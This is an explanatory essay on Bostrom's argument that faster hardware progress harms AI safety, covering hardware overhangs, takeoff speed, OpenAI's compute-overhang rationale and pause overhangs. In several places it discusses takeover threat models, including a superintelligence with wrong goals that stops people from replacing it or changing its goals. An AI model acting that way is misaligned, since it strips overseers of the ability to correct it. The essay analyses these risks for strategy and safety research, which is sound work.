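# Bostrom's argument that faster hardware progress is probably bad for AI safety

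## What did Bostrom argue about faster computers?

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) is about what may happen once machines surpass humans in general intelligence, and what people could do beforehand to make that go well. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when he wrote it. Most of the book concerns the machines and the dangers they might bring, but chapter 14 covers strategy, including which technologies someone worried about those dangers should want sooner and which later. One of his examples is computer hardware. In about a page and a half (pp. 240–242), he argues that faster hardware progress is probably bad for AI safety, though most people see faster and cheaper chips as simply good.

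He relies on a few terms of his own. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, so a program that excels only at chess doesn't qualify. The control problem is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers would want. Bostrom thinks it looks hard and that humanity will probably get only one attempt, because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its goals. The takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. It is fast if it takes minutes to days and slow if it takes decades. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which could be a democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI or a set of global norms with effective enforcement.

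The verdict on hardware also depends on whose interests count. Bostrom reaches it from the impersonal perspective, a standard that counts everyone equally whenever they live, including people whose existence depends on the choice made. By this standard an existential catastrophe, one that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, costs far more than the lives of the people who die in it, because it also costs every later generation. Small changes in its probability then outweigh almost everything else about a technology. (A few pages later he says that the answer flips if only existing people matter.)

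### The argument in steps

Faster computers make machine intelligence easier to build. From that starting point Bostrom reasons roughly as follows.

1. Hardware progress brings superintelligence sooner. That leaves less time to solve the control problem and less time for civilisation to mature, so it is probably bad.
2. Hardware can partly substitute for software. With more computing power, less skilled people can build a "seed AI", a first system capable of improving itself.
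3. Fast computers also encourage brute-force methods such as genetic algorithms, which generate great numbers of candidate programs, test them and discard most. If the resulting systems are messier than carefully engineered ones, the control problem is harder to solve for them.
4. Rapid hardware progress makes a fast takeoff more likely by creating a hardware overhang: when the software for powerful AI first works, available hardware already far exceeds the minimum it needs.
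5. A faster takeoff of this kind adds risk in three ways. People have less opportunity to respond while it is under way. Keeping a dangerous AI away from hardware gets harder, because with faster processors it needs fewer of them. And large projects lose some of the advantage of being able to afford more computers, which is a pity if they are likelier than small ones to solve the control problem and to have acceptable aims.
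6. Unless something on the other side outweighs all this, faster hardware progress is undesirable.

A reader can reject one of these steps and still accept others. For example, someone who thinks the date of superintelligence makes no difference could still worry about unskilled builders or an abrupt takeoff.

Katja Grace (2015) illustrated the substitution in step 2 with hypothetical curves in *Superintelligence 27*, a post for the weekly online reading group she ran on the book. Each curve joins combinations of hardware and software that play the board game Go equally well, so a programmer moving along it can use a worse algorithm and make up the difference with more computation. The curves don't show whether the worse algorithm is also more dangerous, and Bostrom makes that part of his argument conditional. He also hedges on small projects, allowing in an endnote that one might be the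 better bet if the control problem is extremely hard and ability has little to do with size. Small projects may vary more in ability, so one of them might be exceptionally good.

Bostrom's first consideration in favor of faster hardware is that a superintelligence could remove other existential risks. This is relevant to step 1 and is discussed more fully below.

Another argument for faster hardware is that a fast takeoff makes a singleton more likely. Bostrom looked at six strategically important twentieth-century technologies, including the fission bomb and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up was between one and 60 months behind the leader. A takeoff lasting a few days would be over before a rival that far behind had started its own. The winner could then form a singleton, which could prevent the wars, technology races and other coordination failures that might wreck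 the world after superintelligence arrives.

A fast takeoff may be more likely to go badly but less likely to be followed by ruinous conflict. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a slow takeoff has an 80% chance of going well and the world then has a 70% chance of avoiding such conflict, while for a fast takeoff the figures are 70% and 90%. The overall chance of a good outcome is 56% for the slow takeoff and 63% for the fast one. But the singleton is worth having only if the takeoff has gone well, because a singleton run by an AI with the wrong goals is the catastrophe that the book is about.

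Bostrom's last point in favor of faster hardware is the Internet, which cheap hardware made possible and which now helps people who work on the control problem. He remarks that without it he might never have written the book. But he gives this benefit less weight for the future, because hardware is already good enough for many of the tools that help people communicate and deliberate.

Bostrom concludes that "on balance" faster hardware progress appears undesirable from the impersonal perspective. He calls this conclusion tentative and says it could be overturned if other existential risks, or coordination failures after the transition, turn out to be extremely large. He also doubts that anyone can do much to change the pace of hardware progress, and suggests that people put their efforts elsewhere. In the preface, he warns more generally that many of the book's points are probably wrong.

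Bostrom thinks it is useful to know whether faster hardware is good or bad, even though he advises people to work on something else. He argues that knowing the "sign" of a quantity, meaning whether one should want more or less of it, helps with orientation even when nobody can change that quantity. People may later find a way to change it, or its sign may be linked to that of another quantity they can change. In a July 2014 talk at Oxford, *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014), he said that a good signpost has to be visible from afar, and that one must have strong reason to be sure which way it points. "Maximise expected value" fails as a signpost because, although it certainly points the right way, it doesn't help in judging any particular action.

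Bostrom's first example in the talk was hardware. His "best guess" was that slower progress is better, because faster progress leaves less time to prepare and lowers the skill needed to build AI. He did not mention the overhang. He also said the argument was not conclusive, since someone who expected nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) to destroy humanity at any moment might want to try AI as soon as possible. His slides put "No" beside computer hardware and "No" with a question mark beside whole brain emulation and synthetic biology, though the heading describes all the signposts as very tentative.

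### Why later would be safer

Bostrom argues that building superintelligence sooner is worse because the risk of building it should fall significantly over several decades. He grants that a superintelligence that did what people wanted could deflect asteroids, stop pandemics and handle dangerous inventions more carefully than humans do. He also grants that faster chips would be welcome if building it carried the same risk in every year, since waiting would then only prolong exposure to other dangers.

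He has two reasons for thinking so. The first is that research on the control problem had barely begun, so it could improve a great deal. In 2014, most of the best ideas were less than about ten years old, and several dated from when he was writing the book. The second is that civilisation may mature. Violence has declined over the long run, political integration has grown, and people may get better at thinking about abstract future risks. Bostrom says that the strength of this second reason depends on how optimistic one is about those trends.

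The danger of waiting depends on the kind of risk. A state risk grows with the time spent in a condition. Each further year without a defence against asteroids, or with nuclear powers and no authority above them, adds another year's chance of disaster. A step risk attaches to a single transition. Bostrom compares it to crossing a minefield, where running twice as fast doesn't halve the danger. He suggests that creating superintelligence is a step risk, at least if the takeoff is fast, in which case the danger depends on how well people have prepared. He judges the existing state risk to be low. With technology frozen as it stood in 2014, he thought an existential catastrophe within a decade very unlikely. A ten-year delay would therefore add little risk and could give people ten more years to prepare.

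Bostrom's argument also depends on what else speeds up along with hardware. He imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, which would change no outcome because the same events would just happen faster. Making people more intelligent would be fairly close to this, since it would speed up work on both AI and the control problem, though he suspects it would help the control problem more. He can therefore favour cognitive enhancement and oppose faster hardware, even though both bring superintelligence closer. Faster chips leave less time to solve the control problem without doing much to help people think about it. This contrast rests on his view that the control problem requires insight and leaves little room for trial and error. If progress on it comes mainly from experiments on capable systems, extra years without such systems are less useful than he supposes.

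The frozen world also differs from a policy of slowing hardware progress, which would not freeze everything else. Work on synthetic biology or nanotechnology could continue, and humanity's situation could become more dangerous while it waits.

Bostrom argues that the order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive matters more than the date. A superintelligence could reduce the risks of nanotechnology, but nanotechnology would not reduce the risks of superintelligence. Humanity therefore faces both sets of risks if nanotechnology comes first, but only those of superintelligence if superintelligence does. In note 18 he adds that hastening superintelligence helps against other transition risks only if it changes the order of arrival. If superintelligence is due in forty years and nanotechnology in sixty, getting superintelligence in thirty-five gains nothing in this respect, because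 the order stays the same. If nanotechnology is due slightly earlier than superintelligence, speeding up superintelligence slightly could make a large difference, provided that the same fast computers don't speed up nanotechnology just as much. If superintelligence is slightly ahead, delaying it even a little could do real harm.

Bostrom isn't certain even about the preferred order. Facing a lesser danger first might force countries to build better institutions and so prepare them better for the greater one.

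### How much delay is worth

In note 31, Bostrom gives a rule for how long to delay the transition. If people discount future benefits at x% a year and existential risks other than AI come to y% a year, the best time for the transition is as soon as another year's delay would reduce the AI risk by less than x + y percentage points.

He gives no derivation, but a short one is available. Let p be the probability that the transition ends in catastrophe if it happens at time t, and write x and y as fractions. Humanity survives other dangers until t with probability e^(−yt). The transition then goes well with probability 1 − p. Discounting shrinks the benefit by a factor of e^(−xt). If a good transition also puts an end to the background risk, the expected value of making it at time t is proportional to

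(1 − p) · e^(−(x + y)t).

At the best moment the derivative of this with respect to t is zero, which gives

−p′ = (x + y)(1 − p),

where −p′ is the rate at which the AI risk is falling. Delay pays as long as the left side is larger than the right. When p is small, 1 − p is close to 1 and the condition is nearly the same as Bostrom's. When p is large, his version sets the bar too high. At p = 50%, a year's delay is worth having if it cuts the AI risk by only half of x + y, because the prospect that a background catastrophe would destroy was only an even chance to begin with.

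The impersonal perspective gives later people the same weight as earlier ones, so x = 0 and only the background risk remains. Suppose p is 20%, a figure Bostrom picks arbitrarily for another example in the same note, and y is 0.1% a year. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the AI risk by more than 0.08 percentage points, compared with 0.1 under his rule. For a ten-year delay, the chance of surviving the wait is 0.999 to the tenth power, or about 99%, so the AI risk has to fall from 20% to below about 19.2%. That seems a modest improvement to expect from a decade of research. If y is 1% a year, the chance of surviving the decade is about 90.4%, and the AI risk has to fall below about 11.5%, which is much harder to promise.

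Faster hardware has the opposite effect of delay. Chips that bring the transition forward by a year remove a year of background risk, but they also remove the reduction in p that another year would have brought.

A constant yearly rate, y, describes only state risks, so the rule ignores the order in which technologies arrive. If nanotechnology would arrive during the delay and carried a 5% chance of catastrophe, the AI risk would have to fall from 20% to below about 15.8% for the delay to break even, however small y was. The rule's result also depends on −p′, the rate at which the AI risk falls with time. Bostrom gives reasons for thinking that the risk falls, but doesn't estimate how fast.

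### The Great Filter

Kenzi Amodei questioned the premise of low background risk in a conversation with Grace, who wrote up Amodei's objections for the reading group. Amodei thought Bostrom was probably right that people shouldn't celebrate faster hardware, but she saw a reason to doubt that humanity is fairly safe while it waits.

Astronomers can detect roughly 10^22 stars, and nobody has seen a sign of another civilisation around any of them. So there must be at least one step, called the Great Filter, that almost nothing gets past between a star existing and a civilisation spreading through space. The filter may be behind humanity, because life hardly ever starts, in which case there is nothing to worry about. If it is ahead, humanity will probably fail there too.

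The second possibility looks much likelier under the self-indication assumption, the principle that one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. Suppose that an early filter would let one civilisation reach humanity's present stage and a late filter would let a million do so. Finding oneself at that stage then favours the late filter by a million to one. The filter is probably not the sort of AI that Bostrom fears, since a rogue superintelligence spreading through the galaxy would be just as visible as the civilisation it had replaced. This points to dangers that come before superintelligence, including some that nobody has thought of. In terms of the rule, y is high and waiting is dangerous.

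Participants in the reading group had several replies. An AI could destroy its makers, for instance with self-replicating nanomachines, without ever leaving their planet, so an empty sky doesn't rule out AI as part of the filter. A friendly AI might not treat the universe as a stock of resources, and any probes it sent out might be inconspicuous, so some civilizations could have built friendly AI without anyone being able to see it. One commenter thought the known risks combined were not nearly deadly enough to make up much of the filter, and took this as evidence that the filter lies in the past. The group also discussed the simulation hypothesis, since people who may be living in a computer simulation can't draw the anthropic conclusion so confidently.

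The reply about known risks doesn't fully address Amodei's worry, which was largely about unknown ones. The anthropic step is the weaker part of her case. In an endnote to chapter 13, Bostrom calls the self-indication assumption disputed, cites one of his own arguments against it, and lists Great Filter arguments among those that depend on such questions.

Even a late filter would be a doubtful reason to want faster chips. A filter strong enough to explain why we see no other civilisations must have stopped fast-developing ones as well as slow ones. If a civilisation could escape the filter by reaching superintelligence a few years earlier, some presumably would have, and astronomers might have noticed them unless they are hiding.

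### When is there enough hardware?

Amodei also doubted Bostrom's remark that hardware is already good enough for most tools of communication and deliberation. Similar remarks would also have sounded plausible in the past. People could have thought they had plenty of machines in the 1800s, or plenty of computing power in the 1960s. Grace summarises the point as saying that if a trend has brought benefits that were hard to predict, it is hard to conclude at any given time that the benefits are over.

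Bostrom partly concedes this objection in note 20, where he lists high-quality translation, better search, smartphones for everyone and attractive virtual reality as tools that would benefit from better hardware or even require it. The objection is a good reason to doubt his confident claim that the Internet's benefits won't be repeated, but it gives less reason to doubt his conclusion. To overturn the conclusion, the unforeseen benefits would have to improve humanity's preparation by more than the earlier arrival of superintelligence worsens it, and the harms of more computing power are no easier to predict than the benefits.

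## Does faster hardware make the transition to powerful AI more dangerous?

In chapter 4 of his book, Bostrom explains why spare computing power would speed up a takeoff. He models the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If recalcitrance falls by half, the same effort produces twice the progress.

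People can improve an AI through its algorithms, its content (what it knows) or its hardware. Bostrom finds it hard to predict how difficult better algorithms will be to find once a system reaches human level, but hardware looks easier to improve to him. The owner of a working program can run more copies of it or run it on faster machines, which takes money rather than new ideas. If the program runs on a single PC, about a million dollars could increase its computing power by a factor of thousands, but scaling up a program that already needs a supercomputer would cost far more. Bostrom is less sure that extra computing power would also make the system think better, rather than just faster or in more copies.

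With a hardware overhang, the machines for all those copies already exist. *Hardware overhang*, an entry on the website of the research group AI Impacts, also describes the opposite case, in which the software comes before cheap hardware, so the first powerful AI is very expensive to run and stays rare for a while.

The idea is older than Bostrom's book. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that an AI might make sudden jumps in intelligence, and warned that growing computing power makes it easier to build AI without understanding it. Carl Shulman and Anders Sandberg argued in 2010 that if software is the last obstacle to human-level AI, it will arrive in a world full of cheap hardware and change that world more abruptly. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon called this situation a "computing overhang" in 2012. In *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014), Muehlhauser and Bostrom described how people might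 copy the first human-level AIs across existing machines, so that the AIs soon outnumber humans and perhaps think thousands or millions of times faster.

### How large a surplus?

Bostrom links the overhang to the pace of hardware because programmers spend less time with each generation of computers when the next one comes sooner. In a made-up example, the right approach to AI could first work on the hardware of a certain year, but programmers need another six years to find it. If the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years, it doubles three times in those six years, and the surplus is 8-fold. If it doubles every year, the surplus is 64-fold, and a budget that would have paid for one copy of the AI at the start of the six years pays for 64 at the end.

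The example's weak point is its assumption that the wait stays at six years however fast hardware improves. Programmers find better algorithms partly by running experiments, and faster computers let them run more. The surplus is 2 raised to the power of the wait divided by the doubling time, so if hardware improves twice as fast and the wait shrinks from six years to three, the surplus is still 8-fold. Faster hardware increases the surplus only if the wait shrinks proportionally less than the doubling time. That is plausible if progress depends on an insight that experiments can't provide, but much less plausible if it comes from trying things at scale.

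AI itself can also shorten the wait. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, estimated that AI labour had already roughly doubled the speed of AI research and that a shortage of computing power had not held this speedup back, though he thinks it could later.

In chess, powerful enough hardware existed before the software to make full use of it. The supercomputer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang*, by the pseudonymous hippke, reported that the modern program Stockfish reaches Deep Blue's playing strength on an ordinary PC from 1994, three years before the match. This doesn't show that anyone could have written Stockfish in 1994, since its programmers could test their changes on much faster computers. hippke also found that slow hardware weakens chess programs based on neural networks more than classical ones, so the size of any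 hardware surplus depends on the type of software.

### When hardware and software trade off

The six-year example treats AI as a single discovery. In a different toy model, also purely illustrative, powerful AI arrives once hardware and software gains add up to six orders of magnitude (a millionfold improvement), in any mixture. Software improves by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so its efficiency doubles about every year. Hardware improves by 0.15 orders of magnitude a year in the slow case and 0.3 in the fast case.

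| Hardware gain per year | Software gain per year | Arrival | Hardware at arrival | Software at arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.30 | 13.3 years | 100 times better | 10,000 times better |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 10 years | 1,000 times better | 1,000 times better |
| 0.30 | 0.35 | 9.2 years | about 590 times better | about 1,700 times better |

Doubling the pace of hardware progress brings AI forward by more than three years. AI then arrives with ten times the hardware it would otherwise have, and with software a tenth as efficient.

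In this model, the hardware is only just good enough to run the AI when it arrives, so there need not be any idle chips at that point. The risk comes afterwards, if the AI quickly makes its software more efficient. A further tenfold efficiency gain is certainly possible, because programmers on the slower hardware path find it before the AI arrives, but nobody has found it yet on the faster path. Human programmers would take about 3.3 years to find it at the old rate. If the new AI takes only a few weeks, the same machines will suddenly be able to run ten times as many copies.

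The bottom row covers the case where faster hardware also speeds up software progress. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses algorithms whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his invented example, one design makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a small run and four times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. If much software progress is like this, faster hardware still brings powerful AI sooner, but fewer software improvements remain to be discovered when it arrives.

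### Are there idle chips today?

AI developers can get more computing power because chips improve or because they buy more of them. Bostrom's argument is about hardware progress, which is growth in the computing power that a given sum of money buys. The compute build-out is growth in total computing power from spending more on chips and data centres.

Most of the recent growth in training compute comes from the build-out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude. Its older estimate for hardware progress, from 2022, is a doubling every two and a half years, which is about 32% a year, or 0.12 orders of magnitude. By these estimates, hardware progress accounts for roughly a sixth of the growth. The rest comes from giving more of the available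 chips to training and from larger budgets. OpenAI's spending on compute, for example, rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to about $13 billion a year later.

Software improves faster than chips do. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, cites three estimates of the rate of software improvement. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, a 2.8-fold gain a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the yearly gain at about threefold, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed fourfold.

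These rates change the toy model's result. With 0.12 orders of magnitude a year from hardware progress, 0.58 from the build-out and 0.45 from software, the six orders of magnitude take 5.2 years. Doubling the pace of hardware progress brings AI forward by only about six months and gives developers about 1.7 times as much computing power when it arrives, compared with ten times as much in the original example. So hardware progress matters less while budgets are growing this quickly. It would matter more if the build-out slowed, as Epoch AI expected it to. The calculation may also understate the effect of better chips, because better chips give investors a reason to spend more.

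Developers at the frontier now use about as many chips as they can get, which is nearly the reverse of an overhang. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, noted that the price of compute might be rising, as one would expect if algorithms were improving quickly relative to the supply of chips. A system that starts on a giant cluster also can't expand cheaply, as Bostrom imagined a program on a PC could. The second phase of Colossus, a cluster built by Elon Musk's xAI, needed nearly $10 billion of hardware. A thousand times as much would cost at least $10 trillion.

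Lead times, as well as money, limit how quickly a developer can add compute. Epoch AI estimates that a developer can rent up to about $30 million of chips almost at once and buy up to $1 billion of them in about half a year. A data centre costing $10 billion to $30 billion takes two to three years to build, and $300 billion of compute would require new chip factories, which take four to five years. Bostrom expected new factories to be slow, but frontier developers are now so large that they run into these delays before they can add the several orders of magnitude of compute he had in mind.

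Bostrom also described a "content overhang", in which a system could reach human level and then read a whole library within weeks. Developers now train language models on much of the web from the start, so a model has done most of that reading long before it matches people at other tasks.

### Copies on the training hardware

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same cluster to run many copies. The number of AIs can therefore increase suddenly even if no chips were idle beforehand.

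A rough calculation shows how many copies of a model its training chips could run. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running the model, because it also requires calculating how to adjust the network. In another 90 days, the same chips could therefore process about 45 trillion tokens, or 5.8 million a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, that is enough for about 115,000 copies. Chips usually work less efficiently when they generate text one token at a time. If they were ten times less efficient, they could still run about 12,000 copies, the size of a large research staff.

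Better hardware increases the number of copies a developer can run after training, but less than proportionally. Developers with ten times the computing power might train a model about 3.2 times as large on about 3.2 times as much text. Each copy of the larger model would need about 3.2 times as much computing power, so after a training run of the same length, the cluster could run about 3.2 times as many copies. Slower hardware progress would mean fewer copies, but still thousands.

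Whether thousands of AI copies would cause a fast takeoff depends on what they can do without more chips. Progress could be very quick if they can improve their own software mainly by thinking, but if they need large experiments, the copies and the experiments will compete for the same cluster. The doubling of research speed that Davidson reported is evidence against the view that labour hardly helps without more compute, but we can't infer much from it about what would happen if labour grew a hundredfold.

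Full use of the chips wouldn't guarantee a gradual transition either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, a web page accompanying Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on AI risk, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that intelligence probably has thresholds. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual, yet humans can do things that chimpanzees can't at all. If AI crosses such a threshold, a small improvement could make a large difference in every copy at once.

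### A jump in software?

In November 2026, OpenAI published unusual evidence about the pace of software progress. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, the model learns to predict text. The loss measures how badly it predicts, so lower is better. OpenAI reported the loss of 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training.

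Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed OpenAI's pretraining loss for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Each tenfold increase in computing power normally lowers the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in compute should have flattened the curve. The steeper curve suggests OpenAI was using much more compute, getting much more out of it, or both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research.

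In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation, without claiming to know that it is right. On this account, OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it fixed the problems, applied two years of ordinary human research at once, and then did several larger training runs with computing power it had not been able to use before. If the explanation is right, the break in the curve was a small hardware overhang. The company had more computing power than its methods could use, and progress jumped when the methods improved.

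The jump may also be smaller than it looks from the loss figures. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. Two broader indices of AI capability show no such jump, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. METR researchers hypothesize that models differ in how well they use the chance to write longer answers, which could hide the gain.

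On either account, software at a leading company can improve in a burst. When that happens, every suitable chip in a data centre becomes more useful at once, even though it was already being used. Slower hardware progress would leave fewer or weaker chips to run the improved software, but it wouldn't prevent the burst.

### Brute force

Bostrom worried that cheap computing would favour methods that people can use without much understanding. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all of today's leading AI, largely fits that description, because engineers can succeed without knowing how the finished system works. They choose the general design of a neural network and the data, and then a training process adjusts billions of numbers inside the network, a little at a time, until its output improves. Nobody writes the resulting program, and nobody can read it like ordinary code. The process is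 less wasteful than the genetic algorithms Bostrom mentioned, because it calculates which way to adjust each number.

Interpretability researchers try to understand how a network works after it has been trained, but they can't yet explain a large one completely. This supports Bostrom's worry to the extent that controlling a system requires knowing what happens inside it.

It is harder to show that slower chips would have led to more transparent AI. Computing power certainly helped deep learning become the dominant approach. But people who want to save computing power mostly look for more efficient neural networks, which are no easier to interpret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found that better data had made training about 12 times as efficient,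 while better model designs and training techniques had made it about 3.7 times as efficient. Cleaner text helps a network learn more from each calculation, but it doesn't make it easier for people to see what the network has learned.

In the toy model, the slower path leads to software that is ten times as efficient but perhaps just as opaque. Its advantage is that it gives interpretability researchers three more years to work, although some of what they need to study may appear only in the more capable systems at the end.

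### Who can afford to build it?

Bostrom also feared that an overhang would help small projects by making the ability to buy computers less important. At the frontier, the build-out has made it more important. Renting chips for tens of millions of dollars pays for a training run about the size of the one for the Chinese company DeepSeek's V3 model, by Epoch AI's estimate, but the largest clusters cost hundreds of times as much.

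Small projects eventually catch up with any fixed level of capability. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today and a small company has $30 million. If software becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year and chips don't improve, the company can afford to train an equally good model in about 3.4 years. If chips also improve by 32% a year, the wait falls to about 2.7 years, with most of the reduction in training cost still coming from software.

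Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown (2023) explain in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* why faster hardware progress needn't put small projects ahead. Cheaper and more efficient computing has an access effect, which lets more people reach a given capability, and a performance effect, which lets everyone get more from their existing budget. By the time a small company can train today's best model, a large one has spent billions on a better one. Large investors therefore tend to reach new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before smaller projects do.

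This weakens Bostrom's worry about the first superintelligence, as long as raw computing power stays important. A small team with a much better algorithm could still overtake larger projects, and a hardware overhang would help it do so. Later projects also remain dangerous if takeoff is slow or if no leading project uses its position to stop them.

A large project is also not certain to be safer if, as Bostrom allowed, small projects vary more in ability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that large projects average 110 on some scale of competence with a standard deviation of 5, and small ones average 100 with a standard deviation of 10. If solving the control problem takes a score of 105, a large project has an 84% chance of being good enough and a small one 31%. If it takes 130, the small project's chance is about 1 in 740 and the large one's about 1 in 32,000. The small project is then more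 likely to succeed, though either would almost certainly fail.

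## Would pausing AI while chips improve make things worse?

Bostrom treats the hardware overhang as a reason to want slower progress in chips, but in February 2023 OpenAI used it as a reason to build powerful AI sooner. Its statement *Planning for AGI and beyond* argued for a gradual transition to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI describes as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans, over a sudden one. It said that a slower takeoff is easier to make safe, and that reaching AGI early would probably make the takeoff slower "due to less of a compute overhang". The journalist Lovely, in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* (2024), explains that the later AGI arrives, the more chips developers will have to improve it with, and the cheaper those chips will be.

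Bostrom and OpenAI both fear that chips will get ahead of software. OpenAI's remedy is to develop the software sooner, while Bostrom's is to slow the chips. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubles every two years and the software for AGI is ten years away. By then, a dollar will buy 32 times as much as it does now. If programmers finish in six years instead, it will buy only 8 times as much. If chips double only every three years and four months, a dollar will also buy 8 times as much when the software arrives after ten years, and there will be four more years to prepare. Bostrom considers both the smaller surplus of computing power and the later date improvements, but OpenAI's approach gives up the later date to get the smaller surplus.

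### What the case for speed assumes

If takeoff were slow either way, a later AGI would be better than an earlier one, because people would also have the extra years beforehand. OpenAI's argument therefore works only if waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, either because the chip surplus will grow or because coordination will get harder.

Even then, the safety gained from a slower takeoff has to outweigh the time lost. If rushing brings the start of the takeoff forward by five years and stretches it from one year to two, people lose five years of preparation and gain one year in which they can study systems close to superintelligence. Rushing makes sense only if that one year would reduce the risk more than the five lost years would have.

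A slower takeoff might be worth giving up a five-year pause, because researchers could then test safety methods on the systems that matter, and governments often legislate only after they have seen a problem. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* that concrete progress on alignment and monitoring has generally been intertwined with general AI progress. Pachocki's example is monitoring a model's written reasoning, which became possible only once models reasoned in writing. Still, a company has more control over when it builds the next model than over how quickly that model leads to a much better one, so it could give up the five years and not get the slower takeoff.

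The point about coordination was stronger in 2023, when the leading developers were a handful of Western companies. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) reports an estimate by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the leading country is now only four to eight months ahead of its closest rival.

### OpenAI's own chips

OpenAI's argument also depends on the supply of chips growing slowly, since a chip shortage is what would slow the takeoff. In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was in talks to raise up to $7 trillion to build more AI chips. Lovely pointed out that even 1% of that sum would nearly double the previous year's spending on chip-making equipment, and invited Altman to say whether he had changed his mind about overhangs. Astral Codex Ten's *Sam Altman wants $7 trillion* (2024) makes the same objection.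 If AI already uses every chip, it can grow only as fast as the chip supply, but that limit offers little protection if someone tries to increase the supply all at once. On the If Anyone Builds It website, Yudkowsky and Soares call the overhang argument an excuse and say that Altman's rush to build hardware showed it to be hollow.

When asked publicly about the expansion, Altman talked about other things. At an Intel event, he disputed the $7 trillion figure but said that the world would need a lot of compute, according to Fierce Electronics. *Sam Altman’s $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics* (Daniel, 2024) reports that he told critics they could "grind" to help secure the future or write Substacks about why the effort would fail. By August 2025, he was predicting that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres, according to *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally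 screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025). In Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025), he justified the expansion on commercial grounds, saying that the company could spend $300 billion and sell $400 billion in services, and that most of the new capacity was for running models, not training them.

Even chips in constant use become more useful when software suddenly improves, which weakens the reply OpenAI could give that such chips are not a surplus. In early 2025, Altman called a fast takeoff more plausible than he had thought a couple of years before, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s Reddit AMA*. His change of view makes the expansion harder to reconcile with the 2023 statement.

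The company's case for speed has since changed. Pachocki thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that we need defences against other AI, such as AI that breaks into computer systems. He doesn't mention overhangs, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common.

### A five-year pause

The same worry became a standard objection to pausing AI. A pause overhang is the unused capacity to train stronger AI that builds up when governments or companies restrict AI development while chips keep improving. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* (2023) describes a debate whose participants all thought AI was dangerous but couldn't agree on what a pause was or whether it would help. The version they discussed most would ban models above some amount of training compute and leave smaller ones mostly alone.

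Suppose governments impose such a ban for five years and then lift it overnight. If chips double in value for money every two years, a dollar buys about 5.7 times as much compute at the end. Without the ban, the compute used in the largest training runs might have grown fourfold a year, or about 1,000-fold in total. Cheaper chips alone therefore restore very little of the lost growth, most of which would have come from the compute build-out. (On the Epoch AI trends given earlier, the contrast is even greater: 4-fold against about 3,100-fold.)

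The size of the jump depends on what else continues during the five years. The table below assumes that software becomes 2.8 times as efficient each year if algorithm research continues. The last column shows how long the same gain would have taken without a pause.

| What continues during the pause | Gain available when it ends | Equivalent in ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper chips only | 5.7-fold | 9 months |
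| Cheaper chips and algorithm research | about 970-fold | 2.8 years |
| Cheaper chips and growing purchases | about 1,000-fold | 2.9 years |
| All three | about 176,000-fold | 5 years |

A ban on large training runs would probably fall between the first and last rows. Companies could still sell access to their existing models, so they would have a reason to keep buying chips. They could switch many of those chips to training as soon as the ban ended. Algorithm research would also continue, though more slowly if Pachocki is right that algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute.

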